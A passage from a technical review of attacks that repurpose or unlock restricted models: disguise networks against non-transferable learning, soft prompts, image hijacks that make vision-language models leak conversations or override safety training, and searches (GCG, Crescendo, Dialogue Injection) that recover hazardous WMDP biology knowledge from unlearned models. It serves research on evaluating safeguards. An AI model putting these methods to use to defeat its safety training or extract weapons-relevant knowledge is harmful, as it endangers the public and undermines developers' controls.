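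A disguise is useless if it turns a picture of a cat into a convincing approved picture of a lorry. The attack therefore requires a third network to reconstruct each original image, pixel by pixel, from its disguised version, which is possible only if the disguise preserves the content. The attack also trains the same conversion in the opposite direction. Without these safeguards, accuracy in one test was 28% instead of 61%.

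The attacker also uses the restricted model's outputs. The model's predictions tend to be less confident on unapproved images and to put most of them in one or two classes, so the attacker adjusts the disguise until confidence and class proportions resemble those for approved images. The attacker estimates the gradients for these adjustments by querying the model.

These assumptions are fairly generous to the attacker, who sees the model's raw output scores and has 1% of the approved training data and a supply of unlabeled, unapproved images. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are photograph collections with similar classes but different resolutions. VisDA contains computer renderings and real photographs of the same kinds of object. CUTI is a later variant of non-transferable learning.

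| Approved → unapproved | Training | Unapproved, before → after | Approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | Original | 9.8% → 61.4% | 85.6% → 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | CUTI | 9.0% → 64.7% | 85.8% → 82.5% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | Original | 11.0% → 39.8% | 84.5% → 83.7% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | CUTI | 9.9% → 43.5% | 88.3% → 85.6% |
| Renderings → photographs | Original | 6.7% → 21.7% | 93.0% → 91.5% |
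| Renderings → photographs | CUTI | 10.0% → 25.4% | 94.7% → 93.6% |

The gains range from 15.0 to 55.7 percentage points. If an unrestricted model were as accurate on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, the recovery fraction in the first row would be about two-thirds. The model would probably be somewhat less accurate on the unfamiliar STL-10 images, which would make the true fraction higher. Reprogramming recovered much less accuracy when the two kinds of image looked very different, as renderings and photographs do.

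The attack gained slightly more against CUTI than against the original method in all three pairs, even though CUTI's training seems to defend directly against disguise. The training includes blends that have the style of approved images and the content of unapproved ones, and the model learns to fail on them.

Accuracy on approved images fell by 0.8 to 4.4 points, even though the weights hadn't changed. It fell because Xiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't tell which images were approved, and so disguised all of them. An attacker who knew could submit the approved images undisguised, with no loss of accuracy.

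The ability to recognise cats comes from the restricted model, which learned it from approved images and still had it. The disguising network may be large enough to classify images itself, but its training objective never uses class labels, so it can't learn which pictures the model should call cats. The attack restores the model's ability to do on unapproved images a task it could still do on approved ones, rather than giving it a new task. It offers no evidence about abilities that the developer suppressed on every kind of input.

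### Countermeasures at the interface

A service could hide its scores and return only the top label. This would badly hamper the 2020 attack, because a tiny change to the border almost never changes the top label, so the measured slope would nearly always be zero. But hiding scores defends only against training. Neekhara and colleagues point out that their programs for making image classifiers read text need scores during training but can then run on the top label alone, provided the new task has fewer classes than the old one. Someone who trained such a program on a downloaded copy of a model could use it on a service that shows no scores. Training can also work from labels alone, as it did in the attack Ye, Chen and Liu used to sort sideways digits into odd and even.

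Zhang and colleagues tested partial outputs on the satellite pictures. When the service returned only its top label, the local system's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 70.7%. The local network with a border did almost exactly as well without the service, so hiding the scores removed nearly all of the service's contribution. When the service also returned the top label's score, accuracy rose to 80.1%.

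Hiding scores would do less against disguised images, because Xiang and colleagues also trained the disguising network without consulting the restricted model at all. Accuracy was then 59.6% on STL-10, compared with 61.4% under the original training, and 64.0% on CUTI, compared with 64.7%. In the opposite direction, from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by six to eight points. Limiting queries wouldn't stop this version either, since it needs no queries until the disguising network is trained.

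Query limits are more promising against attacks that search by querying the service itself. A cap of a few thousand queries would have ruined the 2020 programs for autism, and the search for readable masks needs millions. But the single-pass method needs only one query per training picture, and those queries look like ordinary use.

Cleaning the input means altering each picture slightly before the model sees it, to try to break the program. Cerreta and Costa tried shifting the masked faces by a few pixels, blurring them, compressing them and changing their brightness. Accuracy fell by at most 2.1 points, presumably because the masks consist of large, coarse regions. The alterations were mild and the same for every picture, and stronger or random ones remain untested. The finer patterns of a learned border might be more fragile, but neither Tsai and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried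 cleaning them.

A service can also look for repeated patterns. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, store the queries that a classifier receives and flag those that are abnormally similar. Reprogramming queries resemble one another because every picture carries nearly the same border, and they report that the method detects the attack. An attacker can send fewer suspicious queries by first training the program on a substitute model and then only adjusting it on the real one. Detection still worked against this approach, but less effectively.

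It isn't clear how widely that result applies. *MalProtect* (2023), which concerns classifiers of malicious software, warns that similarity checks developed for other kinds of data may fail on software. Honest customers can also send nearly identical inputs, as a fixed security camera does all day, and a service would have to avoid flagging them. Cerreta and Costa expect their search to need more resources under monitoring but didn't test this. Similarity checks also haven't been tested against JailNTL, whose disguised images should differ from one another about as much as the originals did.

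Cerreta and Costa also suggest recalibrating the scores to lower the classifier's confidence. They didn't test this either. The usual method divides all the model's raw scores by the same number before converting them to probabilities. This shrinks the differences between the scores but keeps their order and proportions, so an attacker can scale the differences back up unless the service also rounds its answers.

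## Experiments with soft prompts and optimised images on generative models

Reprogramming a language model usually needs no output mapping, so the attacker only has to find the right input. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the standard method, prompt tuning, as an alternative to fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. An attacker with full access to the model can use the same procedure.

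### Learning a prompt through frozen weights

Take a model that has to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. It looks up each token of the passage and question in a table of vectors, which gives a matrix X. The person training the prompt adds a second matrix P, made of extra vectors, and feeds the model both, written [P; X]. The weights θ stay fixed, and training adjusts P to minimise

−Σ log Pr_θ(Y | [P; X]),

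where Y is the correct answer and the sum runs over the training examples. This is the same kind of loss that trained the border for counting squares, and the gradients again pass back through the frozen weights without changing them.

The largest model in the 2021 experiments, T5-XXL, has 11 billion weights and represents each token as 4,096 numbers. A prompt of five vectors has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers, about one for every 540,000 weights. The square-counting border had more than ten times as many numbers as this prompt.

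A soft prompt's vectors enter at the bottom of the network, and each layer computes new versions of them from the layer below. *Prefix-Tuning* instead adds trained vectors at every layer, replacing what the model would have computed at those positions. The original experiments used GPT-2 to describe tables in words and BART, another early language model, to summarise text. Training only 0.1% as many numbers as the model contained gave results comparable to fine-tuning.

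### Prompt tuning against fine-tuning

Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using T5 models of five sizes. Prompt tuning was well behind on the small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion weights the two methods performed equally well, even though fine-tuning adjusted over 20,000 times as many numbers. Prompt tuning also had an advantage on unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the prompted model scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, compared with 54.3 for the fine-tuned model, though fine-tuning did slightly better on two of the other five question sets.

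More recent comparisons are much less favourable. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of adapting Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 27 datasets. The table shows four of them. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the unadapted model's average is a simple mean of its listed scores.

| What training changes | Adjustable numbers | Spotting duplicate questions | Judging film reviews | School mathematics | Average of 27 |
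|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 92.2 | 79.2 | about 57 |
| Soft prompt | 409,600 | 0.7 | 91.3 | 73.6 | 50.0 |
| Prefix at every layer | 34,177,536 | 12.7 | 91.6 | 37.8 | 45.9 |
| Bias terms only | 163,840 | 86.0 | 96.4 | 68.3 | 75.3 |
| LoRA | 14,680,064 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 69.1 | 80.1 |

On average, the learned prompts were worse than no prompt at all. A poor search is a likely explanation. Belanec and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, for every method, and they say that soft prompts would probably need separate tuning for each dataset. Lester and colleagues used a rate 6,000 times as high, although with a different optimiser. Many of the soft-prompt scores are also within a point or so of the unadapted model's, as expected if the vectors had hardly moved from their starting values. A shortage of adjustable numbers can't be the reason,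 because changing only the model's bias terms adjusted fewer numbers and worked far better.

Other results also suggest that the training procedure matters a great deal. *PEFT-Factory* (2025) reports that prefix tuning on a small Llama model scored 96.3, 88.8 and 91.4 on three datasets but 0.8 on a fourth. In *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026), ordinary prompt tuning reached 14.2% on school mathematics problems, prefix tuning 17.8%, and a soft prompt trained with a modified loss 20.5%. Because the model was frozen, the gain from the modified loss came from a better prompt, so 14.2% was not the most that a prompt could achieve.

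That paper also describes prompt tuning as generally less effective on larger models, the opposite of the 2021 finding. The findings may differ partly because the T5 models had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas recent chat models already do many of these tasks when asked, so a learned prompt has less to add.

Learned prompts sometimes match or outperform methods that train more of a model's weights. *Parameter-efficient Prompt Tuning of Vision Foundation Model With Adaptive Focal Loss* (2026) screened for mild cognitive impairment with a frozen vision model, three learned vectors and a trained output layer. The vectors contained only 1,152 numbers, but the system detected more cases than LoRA did with at least 72,576 more. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) reports that a method with learned vectors at every layer performed comparably to full fine-tuning on models of 330 million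 to 10 billion weights, but needed separate tuning for each task.

### Does the prompt select an ability or supply one?

When a learned prompt works, the ability may have come from the model or from the examples used to train the prompt. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tried to separate the two using BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. For each of 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, they trained a soft prompt on 800 facts and tested it on different ones. Knowing where Dante was born shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born, so correct answers would seem to come from BERT.

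They then trained prompts the same way on a copy of BERT with random weights, which stored no facts. It still answered 19.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT. It got most of these right by always giving the most common answer. For example, Antarctica was the answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on.

Some prompts learned subtler patterns. In another control, Zhong and colleagues randomised only BERT's word vectors. This control, similar in purpose to giving words random labels, removes what the model knows about each word but leaves the statistical links between names and answers. For questions about which organisation something belongs to, the learned prompt got 45.8% right, while always giving the most common answer would have got 2.2%. A simple word-counting classifier had learned to predict FIFA for names containing "football",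 and the prompt may have used similar clues.

To see how much this mattered, they called a question guessable if the word-counting classifier could answer it, or if a BERT with random weights or random word vectors could answer it after fine-tuning on the same examples.

| Prompt given to the real BERT | All questions | Guessable | Not guessable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
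| Ordinary tokens found by search | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Learned vectors | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Learned vectors beat the human-written prompts by 34 points on guessable questions and by 9 points on the others. The 9-point gain is better evidence that the learned vectors brought out facts BERT already contained, though Zhong and colleagues can't rule out that some other pattern made those questions guessable too.

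Genewein and colleagues ran a cleaner test with coin flips, where they could calculate the best possible predictions. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every degree of bias, then trained prompts of six vectors for narrower tasks. In one task, the coin always had a 20% chance of landing heads. Training had included such coins, and the prompted networks made the best possible predictions.

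The other task used two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, with an equal chance of getting either. Training had covered both biases. Full fine-tuning reached the best possible predictions, but no soft prompt did, even with 25 vectors. To a network trained on every bias, a prompt works like a record of earlier flips, and no such record can limit the possibilities to exactly these two coins. A record of mostly tails suggests the first coin, and an even mixture suggests a fair coin, which is neither of them.

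Genewein and colleagues also used a short soft prompt to give a simple ability to an untrained transformer, whereas the results so far suggest that prompts only select abilities a model already has. Six learned vectors, containing 768 numbers in total and trained on 256,000 sequences, brought the transformer close to the best possible predictions, both for the two coins and for the full range of biases. The predictions deteriorated quickly beyond 50 flips, the length used in training, and the method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

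This is a difficulty for an otherwise appealing way to measure hidden abilities. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes counting how many learned vectors a model needs before its loss on a task falls to a chosen level:

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T,

where M is the model, D the task's data, n the number of vectors and T the chosen level. A count of one would mean that the behaviour is easy to reach. If no count is enough, the input may be unable to produce it.

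Nordby's tests on small language models gave sensible results. Four soft-prompt vectors reduced a 70-million-weight model's loss at repeating a single token from 19.1 to 0.0004, and repeating a nine-token string nearly as well took 64 vectors. Adding 64 vectors didn't improve ordinary next-token prediction, which the models had already been trained to do. But each vector holds hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, so needing only a few vectors doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The evidence would be more convincing if the same number of vectors failed on an untrained copy of the model. Lester and colleagues found that a single vector gave T5-XXL strong results on SuperGLUE, but they didn't run that control.

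In some of their experiments, prompts failed to override behaviour learned in training. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text, and every output it was trained to produce began with a special marker. On many tasks, prompts for the middle-sized models never produced a valid answer, so the models scored zero. Further training on ordinary text, for a tenth as long as the original training, solved the problem. The largest model responded well to prompts even without this extra training. Soft prompts may therefore work on a larger model even if they fail on a smaller one with the same training history.

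Prompts seem least suited to adding large amounts of knowledge. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that prompts don't directly adapt a transformer's MLP layers, where many researchers suspect models store facts.

### What is lost in converting vectors to text

A service that accepts only text looks up the vectors itself, so a customer can't submit one that isn't in the model's table. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, wrote learned vectors into a downloaded model's table under tokens that anyone can type, so that typed text could invoke them. But this changes the model file, so it only works for someone who distributes the model to others.

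The obvious alternative is to replace each learned vector with the nearest token. Lester and colleagues found that the tokens nearest to a given vector often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts as a whole made no sense. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the converted prompt also loses all of the improvement. Tokens are sparse among the possible vectors, so even the nearest one may be far away.

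A search can instead take tokens into account throughout training. Patel and colleagues tried PEZ, which rounds continuous vectors to real tokens before calculating each gradient, then applies the gradient to the unrounded vectors. On yes-or-no questions about passages, a small T5 model scored 62% with its best soft prompt and 38% with either PEZ or no prompt.

This isn't good evidence of how much worse text prompts perform than soft prompts, because the soft prompt may have done nothing useful either. The two scores add up to 100%, and about 62% of the answers in that dataset are "yes". A model that always answered "no" without the soft prompt and "yes" with it would get exactly these scores.

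The BERT experiment is more informative. On the guessable questions, searching over ordinary tokens achieved most of the improvement that learned vectors gave over human-written prompts. On the others, it achieved only about a quarter of the improvement, 2.4 points out of 8.7. With random weights, learned vectors got 19.9% right and the token search got nothing right. Ordinary text therefore seems worse than learned vectors both at retrieving stored facts and at supplying new patterns, although a better search might narrow the gap.

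In the coin experiment, Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 possible sequences of six heads or tails. None made the networks predict the single biased coin as well as six learned vectors did, so a poor search can't explain the difference.

Text prompts found by search can be effective without being readable. Patel and colleagues trained a small network to propose prompts, rewarding it for accuracy at judging film reviews. A prompt of five unrelated words got 81% of the reviews right, where guessing would get 50%. When they also rewarded natural-sounding language, accuracy fell to 71%, and the prompt still had nothing to do with films.

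### Images as prompts

Users who can submit pictures regain some of the control over the model's input vectors that they lose when limited to text. LLaVA, the open model that Zhang and colleagues reprogrammed with a learned border, has an encoder that converts a picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with the vectors for the words. In version 1.5, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 576 vectors. The user can produce only vectors that the encoder would output for some picture, but can set each of the picture's 338,688 colour values to any of 256 levels.

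An attacker can train such a picture with the same kind of loss as a soft prompt, backpropagating one stage further, through the encoder to the pixels. Training requires full access to the model, but the attacker can then use the finished picture by uploading it to any service that runs the same model or one that responds in the same way.

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a general method. For a set of user requests c, it looks for one picture x that minimises

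−Σ log Pr(B(c) | x, c),

where B(c) is the response the attacker wants to request c. The researchers tested pictures for four purposes on LLaVA: producing a chosen text, leaking the user's conversation, overriding safety training and making the model accept a false statement. Each kind succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the changes to the picture could be small.

For the false statements, the researchers trained the picture to make the model respond as it would to a written prompt, such as one claiming that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome. The training requests didn't have to mention the tower. The result shows that an uploaded picture can have the same effect as a written instruction, which matters to a service that filters only text. Because the picture imitates a prompt that already works, its success doesn't show that images can reach abilities that text can't.

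Attacking a closed service is harder because the attacker has to train the picture on another model and hope it also works on the target. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 40 open models. The pictures overrode safety training in the models used to create them but had little or no effect on others, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model. They transferred partially, and only between nearly identical models, such as the same model at two stages of training. Training a picture on a larger group of models very similar to the target improved transfer considerably. A company that builds its service on a lightly modified open model is therefore more exposed than one whose model isn't closely related to any public model.

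Attacks that change how a model describes a picture transfer to other models much better. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) altered pictures so that models would describe a different scene, and reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models that its researchers couldn't inspect. These attacks may transfer because models that describe pictures correctly have to agree on what the pictures show. But describing pictures is an ordinary task for these models, so the result doesn't show that a picture optimised on one model could make another do a withheld task.

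## Tests on models trained to forget a task

Most of the models in the previous experiments had not undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove an ability. Unlearning appeals to developers who publish their models' weights, because anyone who downloads a model can delete a filter or an instruction more easily than they can restore knowledge that has been removed. But if unlearning only hides the knowledge, the right input may bring it out.

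### How developers make a model forget

A single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*), so most developers would rather adjust a finished model than train a new one without the unwanted text. The adjustment uses one collection of text that the model should forget and another that it should retain.

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the text to be forgotten, so p falls. The loss has no upper limit, and too much gradient ascent makes the model produce gibberish. A variant called gradient difference also keeps the loss low on the text to be retained.

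Preference-style losses come from methods that teach chatbots to favour one answer over another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can make a refusal more likely relative to the real answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) needs only the answer to suppress, and minimises the average of

(2/β) log[1 + (p/p₀)^β],

where p₀ is the answer's probability before unlearning and β is a constant. At the start, p equals p₀ and NPO pushes p down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. After that, the push is 2r/(1 + r) times as strong, where r = (p/p₀)^β. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten billion times less likely has an r of 0.1, and the push is less than a fifth of what gradient ascent would apply. The model is therefore less likely to collapse. A simplified version, SimNPO, does without the comparison to p₀.

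Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's internal signals instead. Let h(x) be the vector that a chosen layer produces for a text x, and h₀(x) the vector that the same layer produced before unlearning. RMU picks a random direction u once and minimises

‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²,

where c and α are constants. The first term drives every unwanted text towards the same meaningless vector, c·u, which leaves the later layers with nothing useful to work on. The second term keeps the vectors for other text close to what they were.

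The tests below also cover Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) and OrthoGrad. ELM trains the model to imitate a less expert version of its own output. OrthoGrad removes from each forgetting step the part that would interfere with the retained text.

All these methods reward a model for behaving as if it had forgotten a fact. None of them locates and deletes the stored fact, so a model that behaves this way after unlearning may still store it.

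### An early result with Harry Potter

The Llama 2 model that Schwinn and colleagues attacked had learned to give generic answers to questions about Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions about the books. The original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. With a learned vector added to its input, the unlearned model reached 30.9%, so the recovery fraction was

(30.9 − 3.6) / (34.5 − 3.6) = 27.3 / 30.9 ≈ 0.88.

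That figure overstates the attack's success, because the original model had one attempt at each question, whereas the attacked model got credit if any of several responses contained the right answer. Some of those responses came from decoding the model's intermediate layers, which requires more than control of the input. Decoding only the final layer gave 25.5%, a recovery fraction of 0.71.

Schwinn and colleagues also drew 100 random answers to each question from the unlearned model without a learned vector. The right answer turned up at least once for 27.8% of the questions. Combining the sampling with learned vectors raised the score to 38.2%, above the original model's 34.5%, which would give a recovery fraction of 1.12. The extra attempts explain the excess, since the unlearned model can hardly contain more information about Harry Potter than the model it came from. A like-for-like comparison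 would also draw 100 answers from the original model.

The experiment is also more convincing because the vectors were trained to produce an opening that didn't contain the answer, and because a vector trained on a quarter of the questions still recovered the answers to 28.6% of the others.

A year later, *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed why it is important to keep the answer out of the target. The researchers trained vectors separately for each question, with the answer itself as the target, and counted how many vectors it took to get the model to produce it. Their most useful test used TOFU, a collection of questions about fictional authors. Llama 2 came out before TOFU, so it can't have known anything about these authors.

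An ordinary Llama 2 needed 3.07 vectors on average. A copy trained on the TOFU authors needed 2.95, and copies that had then unlearned them by seven methods needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. The counts varied enough that a small difference could have gone undetected, but there was clearly no large one. Chen and colleagues also found that one vector could make a model produce a string of 150 random characters, and ten vectors a string of more than 400. The model can't have memorised these strings in training, so the vectors must have supplied them.

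An auditor using this attack would extract the "forgotten" answer from every model, including one that never learned it. Chen and colleagues conclude that learned vectors can't reliably audit unlearning. That seems right for vectors trained towards the answer, but it seems too broad to cover a single vector that works on many questions whose answers weren't used to train it. Still, Schwinn and colleagues didn't try their attack on a model that was never trained on the books, so some of their successes may be lucky guesses.

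### Hazardous biology in WMDP++

Harry Potter is a convenient test subject, but developers are more concerned about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures such knowledge with multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. In August 2026, Diamant and colleagues extended WMDP into WMDP++, which adds attacks on the unlearned model and a check on what else the model lost through unlearning.

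They tested five unlearning methods on two open models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. One of their three attacks, an enhanced gradient search, uses full access to the model to find a prefix of at least 100 ordinary tokens. The other two don't need access to its internals. Dialogue Injection puts an invented conversation before the question, and Crescendo approaches the topic gradually over several turns. In every case, the researchers counted the letter from A to D that the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a model couldn't score badly just by refusing.

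The check for collateral damage used 100 harmless questions in each subject, written by GPT-5.2 on topics close to the hazardous ones. It also used MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge across 57 subjects. These are the biology results for Llama-3-8B.

| Unlearning method | Hazardous, asked directly | Hazardous, best attack | Recovery fraction | Harmless neighbours | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
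| None (original) | 69.1% | – | – | 100% | 60.1% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 0.07 | 26% | 40.2% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 0.44 | 48% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 0.62 | 36% | 49.0% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 0.79 | 29% | 37.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 0.84 | 38% | 53.8% |

Under direct questioning, RMU and SimNPO look almost equally good, since both bring the model down to guessing. The attack separates them:

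RMU: (28.1 − 25.0) / (69.1 − 25.0) = 3.1 / 44.1 ≈ 0.07

SimNPO: (60.1 − 26.1) / (69.1 − 26.1) = 34.0 / 43.0 ≈ 0.79.

A developer who had only asked the questions directly would have had no warning of this.

RMU resisted the attack, but it also badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Accuracy on the harmless neighbouring questions fell from 100% to 26%, again about what guessing would give, and general knowledge fell by 20 points. A model that can't answer ordinary microbiology questions will naturally resist attempts to extract dangerous microbiology from it. But damage alone doesn't produce resistance, since SimNPO did about as much harm to the neighbouring questions and slightly more to general knowledge, and the attack still recovered most of what SimNPO had hidden.

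The cybersecurity version of the RMU model scored 26.6% on the hazardous questions with or without an attack, but its general knowledge score had also fallen, from 60.1% to 23.0%. The model had apparently lost the ability to take a multiple-choice test, so we can't tell from its resistance whether unlearning can remove cybersecurity knowledge without removing other knowledge.

The harmless questions are an imperfect measure. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity set, and the original Llama got all 100 biology questions right, which suggests they were easier than the hazardous ones. Neither weakness is likely to explain a fall of 74 points.

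### When simpler attacks failed and when they won

On Llama-3-8B, neither Dialogue Injection nor Crescendo recovered any hazardous biology knowledge. Scores under these attacks ranged from 24.7% to 25.9% for all five methods, and several were lower than under direct questioning. The ELM model, for example, fell from 33.2% to 25.0% under Crescendo. The same score, 24.67%, recurs across methods and attacks, probably because the models were choosing the same letter for every question.

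On Zephyr-7B with ELM, however, Crescendo beat the gradient search, although it doesn't use gradients. The model got 26.6% of the hazardous biology questions right when asked directly, 49.3% with the gradient search and 54.1% with Crescendo. Dialogue Injection also narrowly beat the gradient search on the cybersecurity questions for Zephyr with RMU, by 31.8% to 31.0%, a difference of only about 16 questions.

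The most effective input for Zephyr with ELM was worked examples from a test of high-school and college biology, rather than a jailbreak. When Diamant and colleagues put these in front of each hazardous question, accuracy rose to 55.8%, compared with 63.6% for the original model with the same kind of help. School biology probably couldn't have supplied the hazardous answers, so this is some of the best evidence in the study that a method had only hidden the knowledge it was supposed to remove. A student revising for an exam could produce such a prompt by accident. On the harmless neighbouring questions, worked examples from the same set raised accuracy from 28% to 93%.

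For the other four methods, worked examples usually left the score near 25% or lowered it to that level. A service that tested only one kind of input could therefore easily choose the wrong unlearning method.

### The gradient search and RMU

RMU's recovery fraction of 0.07 could mean that Llama-3-8B had lost the knowledge, or that the search failed to find a prompt that would recover it. An earlier paper, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), gives a reason to suspect the search. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token in the prompt, tries them and keeps the best. In an RMU model, the chosen layer produces nearly the same vector, c·u, for every hazardous question. Changing a token hardly changes that vector, so the gradient is close to zero and the shortlist is little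 better than random. GCG would then fail even if the weights still contained all the answers.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, designed the enhanced search to address this problem. They put the learned tokens before the question instead of after it, as GCG normally does, because RMU scrambles a text once the model has recognised a hazardous topic, and a suitable prefix can prevent that recognition. They also changed the goal of the search to matching the model's internal vectors to those of the original model, which provides a useful gradient even when the final answer provides none.

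Researchers fitted a prefix to six questions that the original Zephyr model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong, then tested it on the full set of biology questions. With RMU, the prefix raised accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model, so it recovered 70% of the lost accuracy. The recovery was 47% for NPO and 58% for a model that DPO had only trained to refuse. By this measure, RMU protected the knowledge less well than ordinary refusal training.

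Diamant and colleagues attacked the same published RMU version of Zephyr, using the code Łucki and colleagues released. They reached only 36.4%, a recovery fraction of 0.14. The weights were identical, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.70 must come almost entirely from how each group ran the search. The scores under attack in WMDP++ are therefore minimums. RMU may have protected Llama-3-8B better than it protected Zephyr, especially since it damaged Llama-3-8B much more, but the search missed most of the recoverable knowledge in Zephyr and may have done the same in Llama-3-8B.

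A further experiment by Łucki and colleagues suggests that unlearning probably didn't remove the knowledge, at least from Zephyr. They compared the internal activity of the original and unlearned models, found one direction at each layer that distinguished them, and removed it while the unlearned model was running. Accuracy returned to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. A single direction per layer can hold little information, so most of the answers to the more than a thousand questions must still have been in the weights. An attacker who controls only inputs can't remove these directions.

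The enhanced search is more useful to an auditor than to an attacker because it normally requires the original model, and an attacker who had that could ask it the questions directly. An attacker without it could make a substitute by fine-tuning the unlearned model, but the substitute would then answer the questions too.

### Searches that use the correct answer

Some newer tests run a separate search for each question. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write up to 1,500 rewordings of a question, then put them to the unlearned model. On open questions, a judge model compared each reply with the correct answer. The best rewordings were revised further, for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts in all. A question counted as recovered if any prompt succeeded.

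On 100 WMDP biology questions, a search for inputs that produce the correct answer succeeded between 31% and 93% of the time across six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. Asked directly, the same models had scored between 21% and 32%. The search could see the probability of each option and stopped as soon as the correct letter was the most probable. Even a model that knew no biology would eventually give the right letter if its choice shifted with the wording. The 93% rate, for a model trained to reply that it doesn't know, therefore does not by itself show that the unlearning failed completely.

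The models trained with SimNPO and gradient difference reached only 33% and 31% after thousands of attempts, presumably because rewording the question rarely changed their choices. The score seems to depend at least as much on how easily a model's choice changes as on what the model knows. SimNPO had looked weak in WMDP++, where a gradient search recovered 60.1%. The two groups used different SimNPO models, which may also have contributed to the difference.

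Rybak and colleagues also tested open questions about 400 facts from TOFU, where a lucky guess is less likely. Success rates rose from at most 4.8% under direct questioning to between 8.3% and 60% with reworded prompts. But these prompts can give the answer away, because the model writing them had seen the correct answer, though it was instructed not to reveal it. In one published example, the question is where an invented author grew up. The reworded prompts mention her childhood in Karachi, which is the answer, and the judge counted the reply as a leak. That reply isn't evidence that the unlearned model remembered the fact. The model hadn't forgotten it, however, since it had already named Karachi when asked directly, which the judge missed.

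Another prompt asks which "universe" an author's work belongs to, and the answer is that he writes in the Star Wars genre. A reader who had never heard of the author might guess that from the prompt. The experiments don't include a control, which would have been easy with TOFU because the same search could have been run on any Llama model that hadn't trained on its invented authors.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, hope to detect hidden knowledge without attacking the model. They take a question about a subject such as Harry Potter, replace the name with an unfamiliar one, and subtract the model's internal vector for the second version from its vector for the first. If the model contains knowledge of the subject, the differences for many questions should point in similar directions; otherwise they should scatter. The method distinguished Harry Potter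 from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models they tried.

They then made three models forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare, and checked whether the measure predicted how well various attacks would work. Two of the attacks changed only the input. Putting five worked examples before the question changed accuracy by between −12 and +8 percentage points, or at most three questions in each 25-question test. The measure correlated with these changes, with a magnitude of about 0.5, but accuracy recovered very little.

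The other input-only attack was an ordinary GCG search for a suffix, and it often succeeded on every question. But each test used only the five questions with the shortest answers. The search also aimed at the first eight tokens of the correct answer, which may be the whole of a short answer. This has the same flaw as training a vector towards the answer, although ordinary tokens are less powerful than a trained vector.

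The results have other problems. RMU left Llama 2's Harry Potter score unchanged at 0.131, so there was nothing to recover, yet the suffix search has a 100% success rate on that model. The original models, which had not forgotten anything, are listed at 0%. Either the researchers didn't run the search on them or the success rate has little to do with knowledge. The search never succeeded against a method that trains the model to give anonymised answers, and it succeeded in only one of nine tests against gradient ascent. Given the problems above, these low success rates are not a good reason to recommend either method.

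### Prompts combined with changes to the weights

In *POPS*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about pictures and had unlearned facts about particular people. They describe the result as near-complete recovery. The full attack first searches for a prompt suffix, then changes the model's weights by using the replies to fine-tune it. Only the first stage is relevant to what an input-only attacker can do.

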